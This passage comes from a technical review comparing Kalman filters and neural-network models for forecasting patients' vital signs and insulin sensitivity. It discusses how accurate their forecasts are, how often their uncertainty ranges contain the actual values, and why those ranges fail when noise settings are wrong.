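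The predicted variance is also very sensitive to small changes in the gain when the gain is near 1. With $R=9$, increasing the gain from 0.95 to 0.97 raises the implied predicted variance from 171 to 291, but raises the updated variance only from 8.6 to 8.7.

Klein and colleagues tested the method on simulations. In one, the true state kept 90% of its value at each step, with $Q=R=1$. When the Kalman filter and KalmanNet both had the right equation, their error estimates matched. When both used 50% instead of 90%, the Kalman filter underestimated its error and KalmanNet did not.

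With the wrong equation, the Kalman filter settles on a gain of 0.53 and calculates an error variance of 0.53, but its actual error variance is 0.89. The best constant gain with that equation is about 0.72, which would give a calculated variance of 0.72 and an actual one of 0.71. Learning the gain from real errors therefore corrects both the estimate and its calculated variance, at least in this case. In a chaotic nonlinear system, KalmanNet's error estimate was also fairly accurate, while an extended Kalman filter overestimated its own error.

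These tests included no patients, and KalmanNet would be difficult to train on clinical data because it learns from examples that include the true hidden state, which hospital records lack. Researchers could treat arterial catheter readings as the true blood pressure when training a filter for cuff readings, but most variables in a glucose model have no such reference.

### The first clinical experiments

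Like a Kalman filter, GRU-ODE-Bayes alternates between prediction and update, but it uses neural networks for both steps. Between readings, the hidden state follows a neural *ordinary differential equation* (ODE), a learned rule for continuous change without random noise. When a reading arrives, a GRU updates the state, and an output network converts the state into a mean and variance for each measurement.

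De Brouwer and colleagues use two training losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood of each reading under the forecast made before the update. The second compares the distribution after the update with the one Bayes' rule would give, using an assumed measurement noise. For a forecast of 72 mmHg with variance 20 and a reading of 66 with variance 9, the target has mean 67.9 and variance 6.2. The network learns to approximate this target but is not guaranteed to match it exactly.

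The test used data from 21,250 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, with 96 measurements over 48 hours. The models used the first 36 hours to forecast the next three measurements. The last column below was calculated for this report from the squared errors. It gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of Gaussian forecasts with the same errors but a constant variance equal to the mean squared error.

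| Model | Mean squared error | NLL | NLL with one fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-ODE-Bayes | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| T-LSTM (a recurrent network that uses time gaps) | 0.62 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| GRU-D | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| NeuralODE-VAE (learned ODE, variational inference) | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Deep Kalman filter, adapted for missing readings | 0.92 | 1.39 | 1.38 |

GRU-ODE-Bayes had the best score on both measures, and its varying widths helped. Part of that benefit may come from learning that some of the 96 measurements are harder to predict than others, which would not help to distinguish one patient from another. The deep Kalman filter's widths were no better than a single fixed width.

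The continuous dynamics helped most when data were scarce. With 1,000 training patients, the squared error was 0.77, compared with 0.87 for a version that used discrete steps. With the full training set, the two versions' errors were statistically indistinguishable.

The CRU's clinical test used data from 8,000 intensive-care patients in the PhysioNet 2012 challenge. The data included 37 measurements that changed over time, of which only 16% on average were present at any recorded time. Schirmer and colleagues gave the models the first 24 hours and had them forecast the next 24. The CRU came third of 11 models, behind mTAND (a Transformer-like network) and ODE-RNN (which combines a learned ODE with ordinary recurrent updates). The CRU's typical error was about 8% of each measurement's range, compared with 6% for mTAND.

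The CRU did come first at reconstructing each patient's full record, but the models had already seen the readings they had to reproduce, and its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Its closed-form equations also saved training time. One pass through the training data took 114 seconds, compared with 299 for ODE-RNN and 791 for a latent ODE model, although an ordinary GRU took only five. The PhysioNet results include only squared errors, so they don't test the uncertainty estimates, which were one of the main reasons for building a Kalman filter into the network.

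### Simple recurrent networks, tested again

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2025), in *Still Competitive*, asked whether such elaborate designs were necessary for irregular data. Their own model, GRUwE, is a GRU whose hidden state shrinks between readings. Each component $i$ of the state is multiplied by

$$\gamma_i = \exp\{-\max(0,\; w_i\,\Delta + b_i)\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the time gap and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. Some components can fade within hours while others last indefinitely. The same formula carries the state forward to the time of the forecast.

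They repeated the PhysioNet forecasting test with the same data preparation and the same training and test patients, but tuned each model separately. Schirmer and colleagues had mostly kept settings from earlier work. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Model | Schirmer and colleagues | Joshi and Hauskrecht |
|---|---|---|
| GraFITi (a graph network) | – | 0.233 |
| GRUwE | – | 0.261 |
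| mTAND | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| GRU with time gaps | 0.870 | 0.449 |
| GRU-D | 0.873 | 0.672 |
| Recurrent Kalman network with time gaps | 0.703 | 0.680 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.467 | 0.770 |
| CRU | 0.629 | 0.807 |

The plain GRU with time gaps went from well behind the CRU to well ahead of it, as its error fell by almost half. Rankings in this literature evidently depend heavily on how carefully researchers tune the competing models. The CRU may have done worse the second time partly because Joshi and Hauskrecht trained for squared error, whereas Schirmer and colleagues had trained it on the NLL.

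GRUwE also had the lowest squared error on two sets of MIMIC-III records. On the set with more variables, its error was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for GRU-D and 1.24 for the CRU, although the test set had only 200 cases. The comparison did not include GRU-ODE-Bayes.

Like a Kalman filter, GRUwE stores only its current state and updates it when a reading arrives, so it can run at the bedside with little computation. Transformers and graph networks have to process the whole history again for each new reading. GRUwE has no built-in estimate of uncertainty, which Joshi and Hauskrecht list as a limitation, and their clinical results are point errors. Their study weakens the claim that Kalman-style networks give better predicted values, but it leaves open whether those networks give better prediction ranges than a simple GRU with an ensemble or conformal intervals.

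### A latent SDE on 12,000 intensive-care patients

*Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*, from November 2025, evaluates uncertainty estimates on real patient data. It used about 12,000 stays from the PhysioNet 2012 data, each at least 48 hours long. The models received the first 24 hours of data, with its original irregular timing and gaps, and the patient's age, sex and height. They forecast heart rate, mean arterial pressure and temperature over the next 24 hours.

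The two comparison models had the same encoder and decoder as the latent SDE. One replaced the random dynamics with a deterministic ODE, and the other with a recurrent long short-term memory network (LSTM). All three gave a Gaussian distribution for each future reading, so the comparison tests the value of random hidden dynamics, not probabilistic output. The scores below are root mean squared error (RMSE) and CRPS, evidently in standardised units.

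| | Latent SDE | Latent ODE | Latent LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, RMSE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.820 |
| Heart rate, CRPS | 0.478 | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| Mean arterial pressure, RMSE | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.526 |
| Mean arterial pressure, CRPS | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.201 |
| Temperature, RMSE | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.359 |
| Temperature, CRPS | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

The latent SDE had the best scores for heart rate and temperature, but most of the differences were small. For heart rate, its CRPS was 0.001 lower than the LSTM's, while the uncertainty on each score was more than 0.01. Its only clear advantage was over the LSTM on temperature, where its CRPS was 7% lower.

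The researchers do not report coverage for these patients. They draw 95% bands around an example patient's forecasts and take low CRPS values as a sign of good calibration, but a low CRPS may simply reflect accurate point forecasts, as it may in the heart-rate study by Tong and colleagues. For heart rate, there is some reason to doubt the calibration. If the errors were Gaussian, giving every forecast the same correct width would produce a CRPS of $0.819/\sqrt{\pi}=0.462$, slightly better than the latent SDE's 0.478.

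The case for random dynamics was stronger in simulated lung-cancer patients, where the researchers could control the noise. These are the CRPS values for tumour volume, which the models never observed directly:

| Random variation in the simulated disease | Latent SDE | Latent ODE | Latent LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Moderate | 17.4 | 23.5 | 29.2 |
| High | 22.0 | 27.9 | 31.0 |

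The researchers point out that the LSTM model's randomness enters only at the start of the forecast, and later deterministic steps gradually reduce it. A latent SDE adds new randomness at every step, as a Kalman filter does with $Q$. The latent SDE was not better in every case, however, as the latent ODE had a better CRPS for tumour volume with 80% of the time points missing (19.7 against 22.3). The simulated disease was also designed to evolve randomly, which suits a model that assumes random dynamics. The much smaller differences in real patients suggest either that hidden randomness matters less there or that a learned variance output already captures most of its effect.

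### HealthArc: a Kalman-like correction without a variance

HealthArc, which Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation*, corrects its hidden state by comparing what it expected with what arrived. It makes the comparison in the number space of a language model. At each recording time, the language model converts the entries in the chart, with their values and units, into a list of numbers $e$. Another network $G$ predicts that list from the current state $z^-$. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is

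$$r = e - G(z^-), \qquad z^+ = z^- + F_\phi(z^-, r)\odot\tanh(Wr).$$

The residual $r$ corresponds to the innovation in a Kalman filter. If the prediction was perfect, both $r$ and the correction are zero. The model can update the state from a single glucose reading or nurse's assessment without filling in the missing measurements. Treatments, like the input $u_t$ in a Kalman filter, change how the state evolves afterwards but don't shift it directly. During a forecast, the model holds treatments at their last recorded value.

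Zhou and colleagues trained HealthArc separately on 305,236 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV and 116,338 from eICU, a database of American intensive-care units. The model used the first 36 hours of each admission to forecast 41 measurements over the following week. Its mean absolute error, in standardised units, was 0.408 in MIMIC-IV and 0.484 in eICU. The three comparison models included GRUwE, and the best of them had errors of 0.437 and 0.501.

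These are all point forecasts. A Kalman filter must track a variance to calculate its gain. HealthArc learns its correction directly and tracks no variance while it reads the record, so it resembles a Kalman filter but doesn't give a range around its forecasts.

The model's one random element is a shift in the starting state, for which a network gives a Gaussian distribution when the forecast begins. Training draws from this distribution, but evaluation uses only its mean. Zhou and colleagues say that sampling from it instead would make uncertainty intervals possible.

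Intervals made only that way would probably be too narrow. All the randomness would enter at the start, as in the LSTM above, and nothing would represent later chance events or measurement error. Training also doesn't give the distribution the right width. The loss for the forecast measurements favours a narrow distribution, because random shifts generally increase the error. The main opposing influence is a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a width the developers chose in advance. Anyone using these samples would need to add measurement noise and check coverage on separate patients.

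HealthArc produces probabilities for one outcome, death in hospital. Over the first week, their average squared error was lower than that of three survival models in both databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Over longer periods, 415 hours in MIMIC-IV and 494 in eICU, the error was higher than that of a baseline that gives every patient the whole group's survival curve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that events and treatment changes after the first 36 hours make the early record less informative.

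## Which approach forecasts patients better, and whose ranges hold?

Most tests of the hybrid models compared one network with another, so they don't show whether networks forecast better than ordinary statistical methods. A fair comparison of the two families needs the same patients, past readings and forecast horizon. It also has to score accuracy and coverage (how often the ranges contain the actual value) separately, because the model with the smaller errors may not have the more reliable ranges.

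### Nine models on the same patients

Hinrichs and colleagues used nine models to forecast six vital signs: systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), heart rate and blood oxygen saturation. They developed the networks on 22,348 patients from a German heart centre. They tested all nine models on 2,483 other patients from the same centre and 7,477 from American hospitals, using only the first 24 hours in intensive care. From a patient's sixth reading onwards, each model forecast values 5 to 120 minutes ahead, every five minutes.

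| Model | How it forecasts | Data used for fitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Repeats the last value | None | Benchmark |
| Exponential smoothing | Weighted average of past readings, with an optional trend | One vital sign in one patient | Among the two worst at 60 and 120 minutes |
| Theta | Exponential smoothing plus a straight-line trend | One vital sign in one patient | Among the two worst at 60 and 120 minutes |
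| ARIMA | Weighted sum of past readings and past errors | One vital sign in one patient | Barely better than naive |
| AR NNet | Small neural network using the last six readings | One vital sign in one patient | Poor at 5 minutes, then the best of the single-patient models |
| N-BEATS, N-HiTS | Larger neural networks | One vital sign in thousands of patients | Clearly better than all the models above |
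| Transformer | Neural network | All six vital signs in thousands of patients | Second overall |
| GRU | Recurrent neural network | All six vital signs in thousands of patients | Best overall |

The GRU was the most accurate method, followed by the Transformer, in both the German and the American test patients. The networks were only slightly more accurate than the simpler methods when forecasting five minutes ahead, but the difference grew at longer horizons.

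The overall ranking averages percentage errors across vital signs, which is awkward because it gives central venous pressure far more influence than mean arterial pressure. An error of 2 mmHg is 22% of a typical central venous pressure of 9 mmHg but less than 3% of a typical mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg. But the networks also beat the statistical models when the vital signs are scored separately, so the main finding doesn't depend on this average.

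At long horizons, exponential smoothing did worse than repeating the last value. Without a trend, exponential smoothing makes the same forecasts as a random-walk Kalman filter whose gain has settled, and repeating the last value is the special case where the gain is 1. But Hinrichs and colleagues let the software add a trend whenever that seemed to fit the patient's record better.

Suppose a patient's mean pressure has fallen from 80 to 72 mmHg over the last 20 minutes, or 2 mmHg per reading. A model that continues this trend for two hours forecasts 24 mmHg. Even if the trend weakens by 10% at every step, the forecast is 55 mmHg. Staff would intervene long before pressure fell that low, but a model fitted to one patient's record cannot learn this. Hinrichs and colleagues suspect that over-reliance on recent trends explains the poor results.

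### One patient's readings against thousands of patients

The models in this study differ in two ways at once: in their design and in how many patients they learned from.

| | Fitted to one patient | Fitted to thousands of patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical model** | Exponential smoothing, Theta, ARIMA | None |
| **Neural network** | AR NNet | N-BEATS, N-HiTS, GRU, Transformer |

The software refitted each statistical model from scratch for every forecast, using five readings at first and never more than about 288, or 24 hours' worth. The large networks had already been trained on data from 19,865 patients.

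Two results suggest that the number of patients a model learned from mattered more than its design. N-BEATS and N-HiTS used a single vital sign, as the statistical models did, and still outperformed them by a large margin. AR NNet is also a neural network, but it learned from one patient at a time and did not consistently beat the naive forecast. The study did not include a statistical model fitted to all the patients, which would have been a much better test.

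Even a very simple pooled model could reproduce part of the pattern. Let $\mu$ be the average pressure among all patients and $r_h$ the correlation between readings $h$ steps apart. The best linear forecast from the last reading is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \mu + r_h\,(y_t-\mu).$$

If the readings have variance $\sigma^2$, this forecast has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2(1-r_h^2)$, while repeating the last value has one of $2\sigma^2(1-r_h)$. The ratio of the first to the second is $(1+r_h)/2$. If, for illustration, the correlation were 0.95 at five minutes and 0.5 at two hours, the pooled forecast's root-mean-square error would be about 1% smaller at five minutes and 13% smaller at two hours. Two numbers learned from other patients could therefore produce an advantage that grows with the horizon.

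### Linear and statistical models with the same training patients

Nie and colleagues trained 12 models on the same 38,591 windows of intensive-care data and compared them with a baseline that repeats the last value. None was a Kalman filter, but one, DLinear, forecasts with a weighted sum of past readings, as a Kalman filter does once its gain is constant. The errors below are mean absolute errors in normalised units, for six vital signs over the next six hours.

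| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| GRU-D | 0.376 |
| PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN (Nie and colleagues' own network) | 0.377 |
| iTransformer | 0.378 |
| DLinear | 0.382 |
| PatchTST (the weakest trained model) | 0.397 |
| Repeating the last value | 0.452 |

DLinear achieved 93% of GRU-D's improvement over repeating the last value. Most of the gain on these data therefore came from learning about patients in general, and little of it required a nonlinear network. The share could differ in the German study, because its five-minute readings are less smooth than these hourly values.

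The differences among the leading networks are tiny. GRU-D had the lowest absolute error and PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN the lowest squared error. When Nie and colleagues resampled the test patients, GRU-D's small lead in absolute error over their own network persisted in all five training runs. Giving their network 48 hours of history instead of 24 did not improve its forecasts. The network also smoothed over abrupt changes in blood pressure and predicted the direction of change correctly only 45% of the time.

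Lerner, Feydy and colleagues (2026) compared a pooled statistical model, StructGP, with a neural network in *Differentiable latent structure discovery for interpretable forecasting in clinical time series*. StructGP is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that all of a patient's readings, past and future, follow one joint Gaussian distribution. The correlation between two readings depends on the time between them and on which variables they measure. With a single noise-free past reading, a Gaussian process gives the pooled forecast above, with a variance of $\sigma^2(1-r_h^2)$. A Kalman filter gives exactly the same forecasts for some patterns of correlation, and can approximate them for the smooth pattern in StructGP.

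In StructGP, each variable has its own source of random variation, and some variables also respond to the sources of others. A penalty during training removes links that contribute little. The comparison network, GraFITi, is the graph network that ranked first in Joshi and Hauskrecht's test. It gives only point forecasts.

The first test covered 1,008 patients with septic shock, a severe infection that lowers blood pressure. The models used 18 hours of data to forecast the next six hours of mean arterial pressure, creatinine and the dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. With 18 input variables, StructGP and GraFITi had nearly the same typical error, at 0.63 and 0.62 standard deviations.

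GraFITi did better on 12,000 patients from the PhysioNet 2012 data, where the models used 24 hours of readings to forecast 41 variables over the next 24 hours. StructGP's mean absolute error was 6% higher and its mean squared error 41% higher, so it made more very large errors. This test had ten times as many training patients (7,200 against 705), which may have helped GraFITi, the more flexible model, but the variables and the horizon also differed.

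StructGP had the lower absolute error on 19 variables and GraFITi on 18. But StructGP's 19 include pH and a marker for mechanical ventilation, where its errors were close to zero, so those values must barely vary in the scaled data. GraFITi was better on heart rate, systolic pressure and level of consciousness, and the two tied on mean arterial pressure.

Glucose research shows that a network can learn from a single patient. Shen and Kleinberg (2025), in *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM*, trained a separate recurrent network for each person with type 1 diabetes. One of their datasets had 126 people with an average of 403 days of sensor readings. At one reading every five minutes, that is about 116,000 readings per person, around 400 times as many as the statistical models in the German study ever had.

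Their method retrains each network on new weekly data if the person's glucose pattern has changed. This reduced the typical 30-minute forecast error from 14.6 to 10.2 mg/dL in that dataset, and from 17.2 to 13.4 in another with 226 people. For someone new to glucose sensors, Shen and Kleinberg pick whichever of 20 networks trained on other people has the smallest error on the person's first day, then retrain it daily. They use a Kalman filter only to smooth the training data, and they report point errors. A network can therefore learn from one person if the record is long enough, and Sengupta and colleagues showed that a Kalman filter can learn from a thousand patients at once.

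### A 90% range that covered 94%

In *Artificial Intelligence Based Insulin Sensitivity Prediction for Personalized Glycaemic Control*, Benyó, Paláncz and colleagues (2020) tested whether a neural network could replace the statistical model that STAR, an insulin-dosing protocol, uses to forecast a patient's insulin sensitivity. They compared the coverage of the two models on the same patients, using 26,033 pairs of current and next sensitivity values from people treated with STAR in Christchurch between June 2016 and August 2019.

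Benyó and colleagues built two networks that take only the current sensitivity as input. The first divides the possible sensitivities into 100 equal bins and gives a probability for each. It then fits a Gaussian curve to these probabilities and uses the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles as the 90% range. The second, a *mixture density network*, outputs a weighted sum of ten Gaussians. The two networks' ranges were almost identical, and the team compared the first network with STAR's original forecast model.

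| | Inside STAR's range | Outside STAR's range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the network's range** | 88.5% | 5.4% | 93.9% |
| **Outside the network's range** | 1.6% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| **Total** | 90.1% | 9.9% | 100% |

Benyó and colleagues call these totals "true rates" and conclude that the network is somewhat more accurate. But a 90% range should contain 90% of outcomes, and STAR's model met that target almost exactly. The network's ranges contained 93.9%, so they were too wide on average. If the errors were Gaussian and every range was too wide by the same proportion, the network's ranges would be 14% wider than necessary.

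In 5.4% of cases, only the network's range contained the outcome. This is not evidence of better forecasting either, because widening all of STAR's ranges would also have captured more outcomes without any new information about the patients.

The Gaussian curve may explain the excess coverage. Suppose 90% of changes in sensitivity have a standard deviation of 1 unit and 10% have one of 3. The overall standard deviation is then 1.34, which is too large for most changes and too small for the rest. The 90% range of a Gaussian with that standard deviation would contain 93% of the changes.

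The network also had an easier test than STAR's model, because about four-fifths of the pairs in the comparison were probably data it had been trained on. Benyó and colleagues used 80% of the pairs for training and do not say that they calculated coverage on the other 20%. No count out of those roughly 5,207 remaining pairs would produce the four proportions they printed, which have six decimal places. The smallest total that fits all four is 25,950. The test data were new to STAR's model, which its developers had fitted to records from the older SPRINT protocol.

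This may not have changed the network's coverage much, because a network with one input can't easily memorise individual patients. But the result still doesn't show what the network's coverage would be in new patients.

### What the widths would add

Benyó and colleagues plot the network's ranges but give no widths for STAR's model. Width matters because STAR chooses the dose from the edge of the forecast range, so a wider range usually means less insulin and somewhat looser glucose control, as in simulations by Uyttendaele and colleagues.

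The *interval score* combines width and coverage. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, it is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\; 0,\; y-u).$$

A lower score is better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the penalty for a miss is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the range. The score equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the two limits, so it is lowest on average when the limits are the correct 5th and 95th percentiles.

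For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the correct 90% range has an average score of $4.13\sigma$. Making it 14% wider raises this to $4.22\sigma$, only 2% worse. The network could make up for this loss if the widths of its ranges better matched how predictable each patient was. The coverage figures therefore show that STAR's ranges were closer to their stated probability, but not which model's ranges were better overall.

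In a later paper, *In-silico Simulation Based Evaluation of Insulin Prediction Method for Personalized Medical Treatment* (2021), Szabo, Szlavecz and colleagues from the same group tested the two networks on virtual patients built from treatment records. They report that the networks predicted as accurately as STAR's existing model, or better in some respects. Each forecast affects the simulated treatment, so the width of the predicted range has consequences in this test.

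*Comparison of Three Artificial Intelligence Methods for Predicting 90% Quantile Interval* (2023) added a network that predicts the two quantiles directly, which avoids the Gaussian assumption. The study used 820 treatment episodes from 606 patients and scored the networks on their success rate, an "interval ratio" and an "I-Score". *Classification-based deep neural network vs mixture density network models for insulin sensitivity* (2023) again found neural networks at least as accurate as STAR's model, this time with data from three groups of patients, and called for clinical trials.

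### When a model is certain, is it more accurate?

For the septic-shock patients, StructGP's 95% ranges contained 96% of readings over six hours. The model's accuracy gives an idea of how wide those ranges had to be. Lerner and colleagues rescaled each variable to a standard deviation of about 1. Always forecasting the overall average would therefore give a typical error of about 1, and a range of 1.96 either side of that average would contain 95% of readings.

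StructGP's typical error was 0.42 for creatinine, so a correct Gaussian range could be 58% narrower than this fixed one. For mean arterial pressure, the error was 0.84, so the range could be only 16% narrower. Blood pressure ranges with good coverage would therefore be not much more informative than giving every patient the same range.

Without the constraints on links between variables, the typical error rose to 3.02, three times the error of always forecasting the average. The 18 variables have 306 possible links, probably too many to estimate from 705 patients. Yet this model's ranges still contained 84% of readings. If its errors were roughly Gaussian, the ranges must have extended about 4.2 standard deviations either way, more than twice as far as the fixed range that contains 95% of readings.

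Forecasting for up to six days from the first 24 hours of data was much harder. StructGP's coverage fell to 91%, and its typical error was 1.04, no better than the average. Lerner and colleagues then added three "latent pathways", typical courses of illness that the model learns from all patients and shifts in time to match each new patient. This raised coverage to 93% and lowered the error to 0.97, compared with 0.95 for GraFITi.

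On the PhysioNet data, Lerner and colleagues split the forecasts into three equal groups by StructGP's predicted variance. The table gives mean absolute errors multiplied by 100 and mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

| StructGP's certainty | Absolute error: StructGP | Absolute error: GraFITi | Squared error: StructGP | Squared error: GraFITi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.46 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
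| Moderate | 2.96 | 2.81 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Low | 3.05 | 2.80 | 3.59 | 2.27 |

StructGP's absolute error was 24% higher when its certainty was low than when it was high, so the variance does help to identify less reliable forecasts. GraFITi's error also rose, by 11%, which suggests that some of those forecasts were hard for any model. (All of these errors are lower than the models' overall averages, so the two analyses probably weight the variables differently.)

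In the high-certainty group, StructGP had a slightly lower absolute error than GraFITi, but the confidence intervals overlap and GraFITi had the lower squared error. Lerner and colleagues' statement that StructGP slightly outperformed GraFITi in this group is therefore true only of the absolute error. Users can tell from StructGP's variance which of its forecasts to trust more, but those forecasts are not clearly better than GraFITi's.

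As in an ordinary Kalman filter, StructGP's variance depends on which measurements staff took and when, not on the measured values, so a sudden collapse in blood pressure doesn't widen its ranges. Lerner and colleagues did not report coverage for the three groups, so it is unclear whether the ranges widened by the right amount.

### Good ranges, weak warnings

Nie and colleagues tested several output distributions on the same patients. A joint distribution links forecasts for different vital signs and hours, while an independent one treats each forecast separately. The Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian but allows more extreme values. DeepVAR is a recurrent network that also outputs a distribution.

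| Output | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 80% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Student-t (PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN) | 53.3% | 83.1% | 95.8% | 0.273 |
| Independent Student-t | 49.0% | 80.0% | 95.3% | 0.275 |
| DeepVAR | 56.1% | 84.3% | 95.4% | 0.276 |
| Independent Gaussian | 55.5% | 83.7% | 95.1% | 0.277 |
| Joint Gaussian | 57.7% | 85.5% | 95.8% | 0.278 |

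The Gaussian versions have nearly correct 95% ranges, but their 50% ranges are too wide. Many small errors and a few large ones would explain this. In the insulin-sensitivity example above, one case in ten has three times the usual spread. A single Gaussian's 50% range then contains 59% of outcomes, but its 95% range contains 95%, so a paper that reported only 95% coverage would not show the problem.

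These ranges were fairly reliable, but the risk score that Nie and colleagues derived from the same forecasts was poorly calibrated and predicted deterioration poorly. They measured discrimination with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen window followed by an event gets a higher score than one not followed by an event, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The forecast-based score had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.650 for a GRU-D network trained to predict the event directly and 0.640 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

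If 5% of windows triggered an alert, the forecast-based score would catch 10% of the windows followed by an event, GRU-D 16% and logistic regression 20%. Only about 83 of the 7,987 test windows were followed by an event, so these percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 17 windows. The ranking of the three methods is therefore uncertain, but none would make a good alarm.

The score would also have been of little use in deciding when to act. For a treatment threshold $p$, *net benefit* is the share of windows with a correct alert, minus the share with a false alert multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. At a threshold of 1%, the forecast-based score had a net benefit of 0.00042, only slightly more than the 0.00039 from alerting in every window. At thresholds from 10% to 20%, its net benefit was negative, so giving no alerts would have been better.

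Nie and colleagues suggest that training on the likelihood of future vital signs doesn't ensure the model keeps the rare features that precede an event. The likelihood averages over hundreds of thousands of mostly routine readings, while the event is rare. The six vital signs may also leave out much of what matters, since they include no laboratory results or treatments.

### The comparisons side by side

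Of the studies below, only Benyó and colleagues give coverage for both a state-space forecast and a neural network on the same patients. The clinical tests of the latent SDE and the CRU include no coverage figures, and Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of vital-sign intervals shows coverage only on a relative scale.

| Study and data | Models | Accuracy | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinrichs and colleagues: 2,483 German and 7,477 American heart-surgery patients, 5 to 120 minutes ahead | Five statistical models, four pooled networks | GRU best; exponential smoothing and Theta worst at 60 and 120 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
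| Benyó and colleagues: 26,033 pairs of insulin-sensitivity values | STAR's forecast model; neural network | Not reported | 90% ranges: 90.1%; 93.9% | Network's plotted; STAR's not reported |
| Lerner and colleagues: septic shock, 6 hours ahead | StructGP; GraFITi | Typical error 0.63; 0.62 | 95% ranges: 96%; GraFITi gives none | Not reported |
| Lerner and colleagues: septic shock, up to 6 days ahead | StructGP with latent pathways; GraFITi | Typical error 0.97; 0.95 | 95% ranges: 93%; GraFITi gives none | Not reported |
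| Lerner and colleagues: PhysioNet 2012, up to 24 hours ahead | StructGP; GraFITi | Absolute error 0.037; 0.035 | Not reported; GraFITi gives no ranges | Not reported |
| Nie and colleagues: 1,029 intensive-care test patients, 1 to 6 hours ahead | PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN; GRU-D; DLinear | Absolute error 0.377; 0.376; 0.382 | 95% ranges: 95.8%; the other two give none | Measured, but not in the main results |
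| Shen and Kleinberg: 126 and 226 people with type 1 diabetes, 30 minutes ahead | Personal recurrent networks | Typical error 10.2 and 13.4 mg/dL | Not reported | Not reported |

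## Why do stated ranges fail in noisy clinical data, and what repairs them?

Most coverage figures in those comparisons come from patients who had the same monitors and kind of care as the patients whose data were used to fit the models. Ranges that hold for these patients can fail when the instruments, patients or treatment change.

| Cause | Effect on a Kalman filter | Effect on a neural network | Main repair |
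|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise settings | $Q$ and $R$ give the wrong width | The learned width matches the training monitors | Re-estimate the noise from recent errors |
| Artefacts | A false reading moves the estimate without widening the range | A false input can produce any output | Heavy-tailed errors; signal checks |
| Readings ordered because a patient looks ill | The filter treats the timing as meaningless | The network learns one hospital's habits | Timing as an input; separate calibration |
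| Unrecorded or changing treatment | The forecast is off in one direction | The network predicts the old pattern of care | Doses as inputs; recent outcomes |
| New hospital or population | All the settings may be wrong | The learned patterns may not apply | Local recalibration |

### Wrong noise settings

Suppose the blood-pressure filter from the earlier example keeps its setting of $R=9$, but a badly flushed catheter line gives the readings a true error variance of 25. Before the reading, the variance of the predicted pressure is 20, and the filter uses its usual gain of 0.690. It calculates an updated variance of 6.2, but the true variance is

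$$(1-K)^2 \times 20 + K^2 \times 25 = 13.8.$$

An hour of random change adds 4 to both variances. The filter then adds 9 for measurement error, giving a total of 19.2 and a 95% range of ±8.6 mmHg for the next reading. The true variance is $13.8+4+25=42.8$, a standard deviation of 6.5 mmHg, so the range covers only about 81% of readings.

The wrong $R$ barely affects the predicted values. With the correct $R$, the filter's errors would have a standard deviation of 6.3 mmHg instead of 6.5, so a study that reported only point errors would probably miss the fault. But the correct filter's range would be ±12.4 mmHg. If the latest reading is 66, it would also estimate a 1.2% chance of the next one falling below 55, seven times the estimate from the filter with the wrong $R$.

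More readings don't help, because coverage stays at about 81% once the gain has settled. A network trained on monitors with an error variance of 9 could at best match the filter's forecasts and range widths, and its coverage would also drop to 81% on the noisier monitors.

*Innovation monitoring* can detect the problem. The squared standardised innovations should average 1, but for this filter they average 2.2. Over 24 hourly readings, a correct filter's average would exceed 1.6 only about one time in 40, so if a filter has this problem, a day of data would usually be enough to detect it.

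*Adaptive noise estimation* corrects the filter's measurement noise variance, $R$. This filter's squared innovations average 38.4 in the long run. Subtracting 8.3, the variance the filter calculates for its error in estimating the true pressure, leaves about 30 as a first estimate of $R$. That is too high, because the actual error variance was larger than the filter calculated. Running the filter again with $R=30$ and repeating the subtraction gives 24, and a third round gives 25.

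The calculation relies on a correct $Q$ and a long record. With only 24 readings, the estimated innovation variance has a standard error of almost 30%. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but responds more slowly when a line starts to fail. The size of the innovations also can't be used to tell whether $R$ or $Q$ should change. Raising $R$ gives new readings less weight, which is right for a faulty line, while raising $Q$ gives them more, which is right for a patient who has become unstable.

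In *Pathspace Kalman Filters with Dynamic Process Uncertainty for Analyzing Time-course Data*, Agrahar, Poole and colleagues (2024) let $Q$ vary over time. At each time point, their filter moves $Q$ towards the current mismatch between the model's prediction and the data, so $Q$ rises wherever the model stops fitting. They tested the filter on simulated data and on 1.8 million measurements of gene activity. The filter processes the whole record repeatedly, including later readings, so it suits the analysis of past records better than bedside forecasting.

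### Leaving out a source of noise

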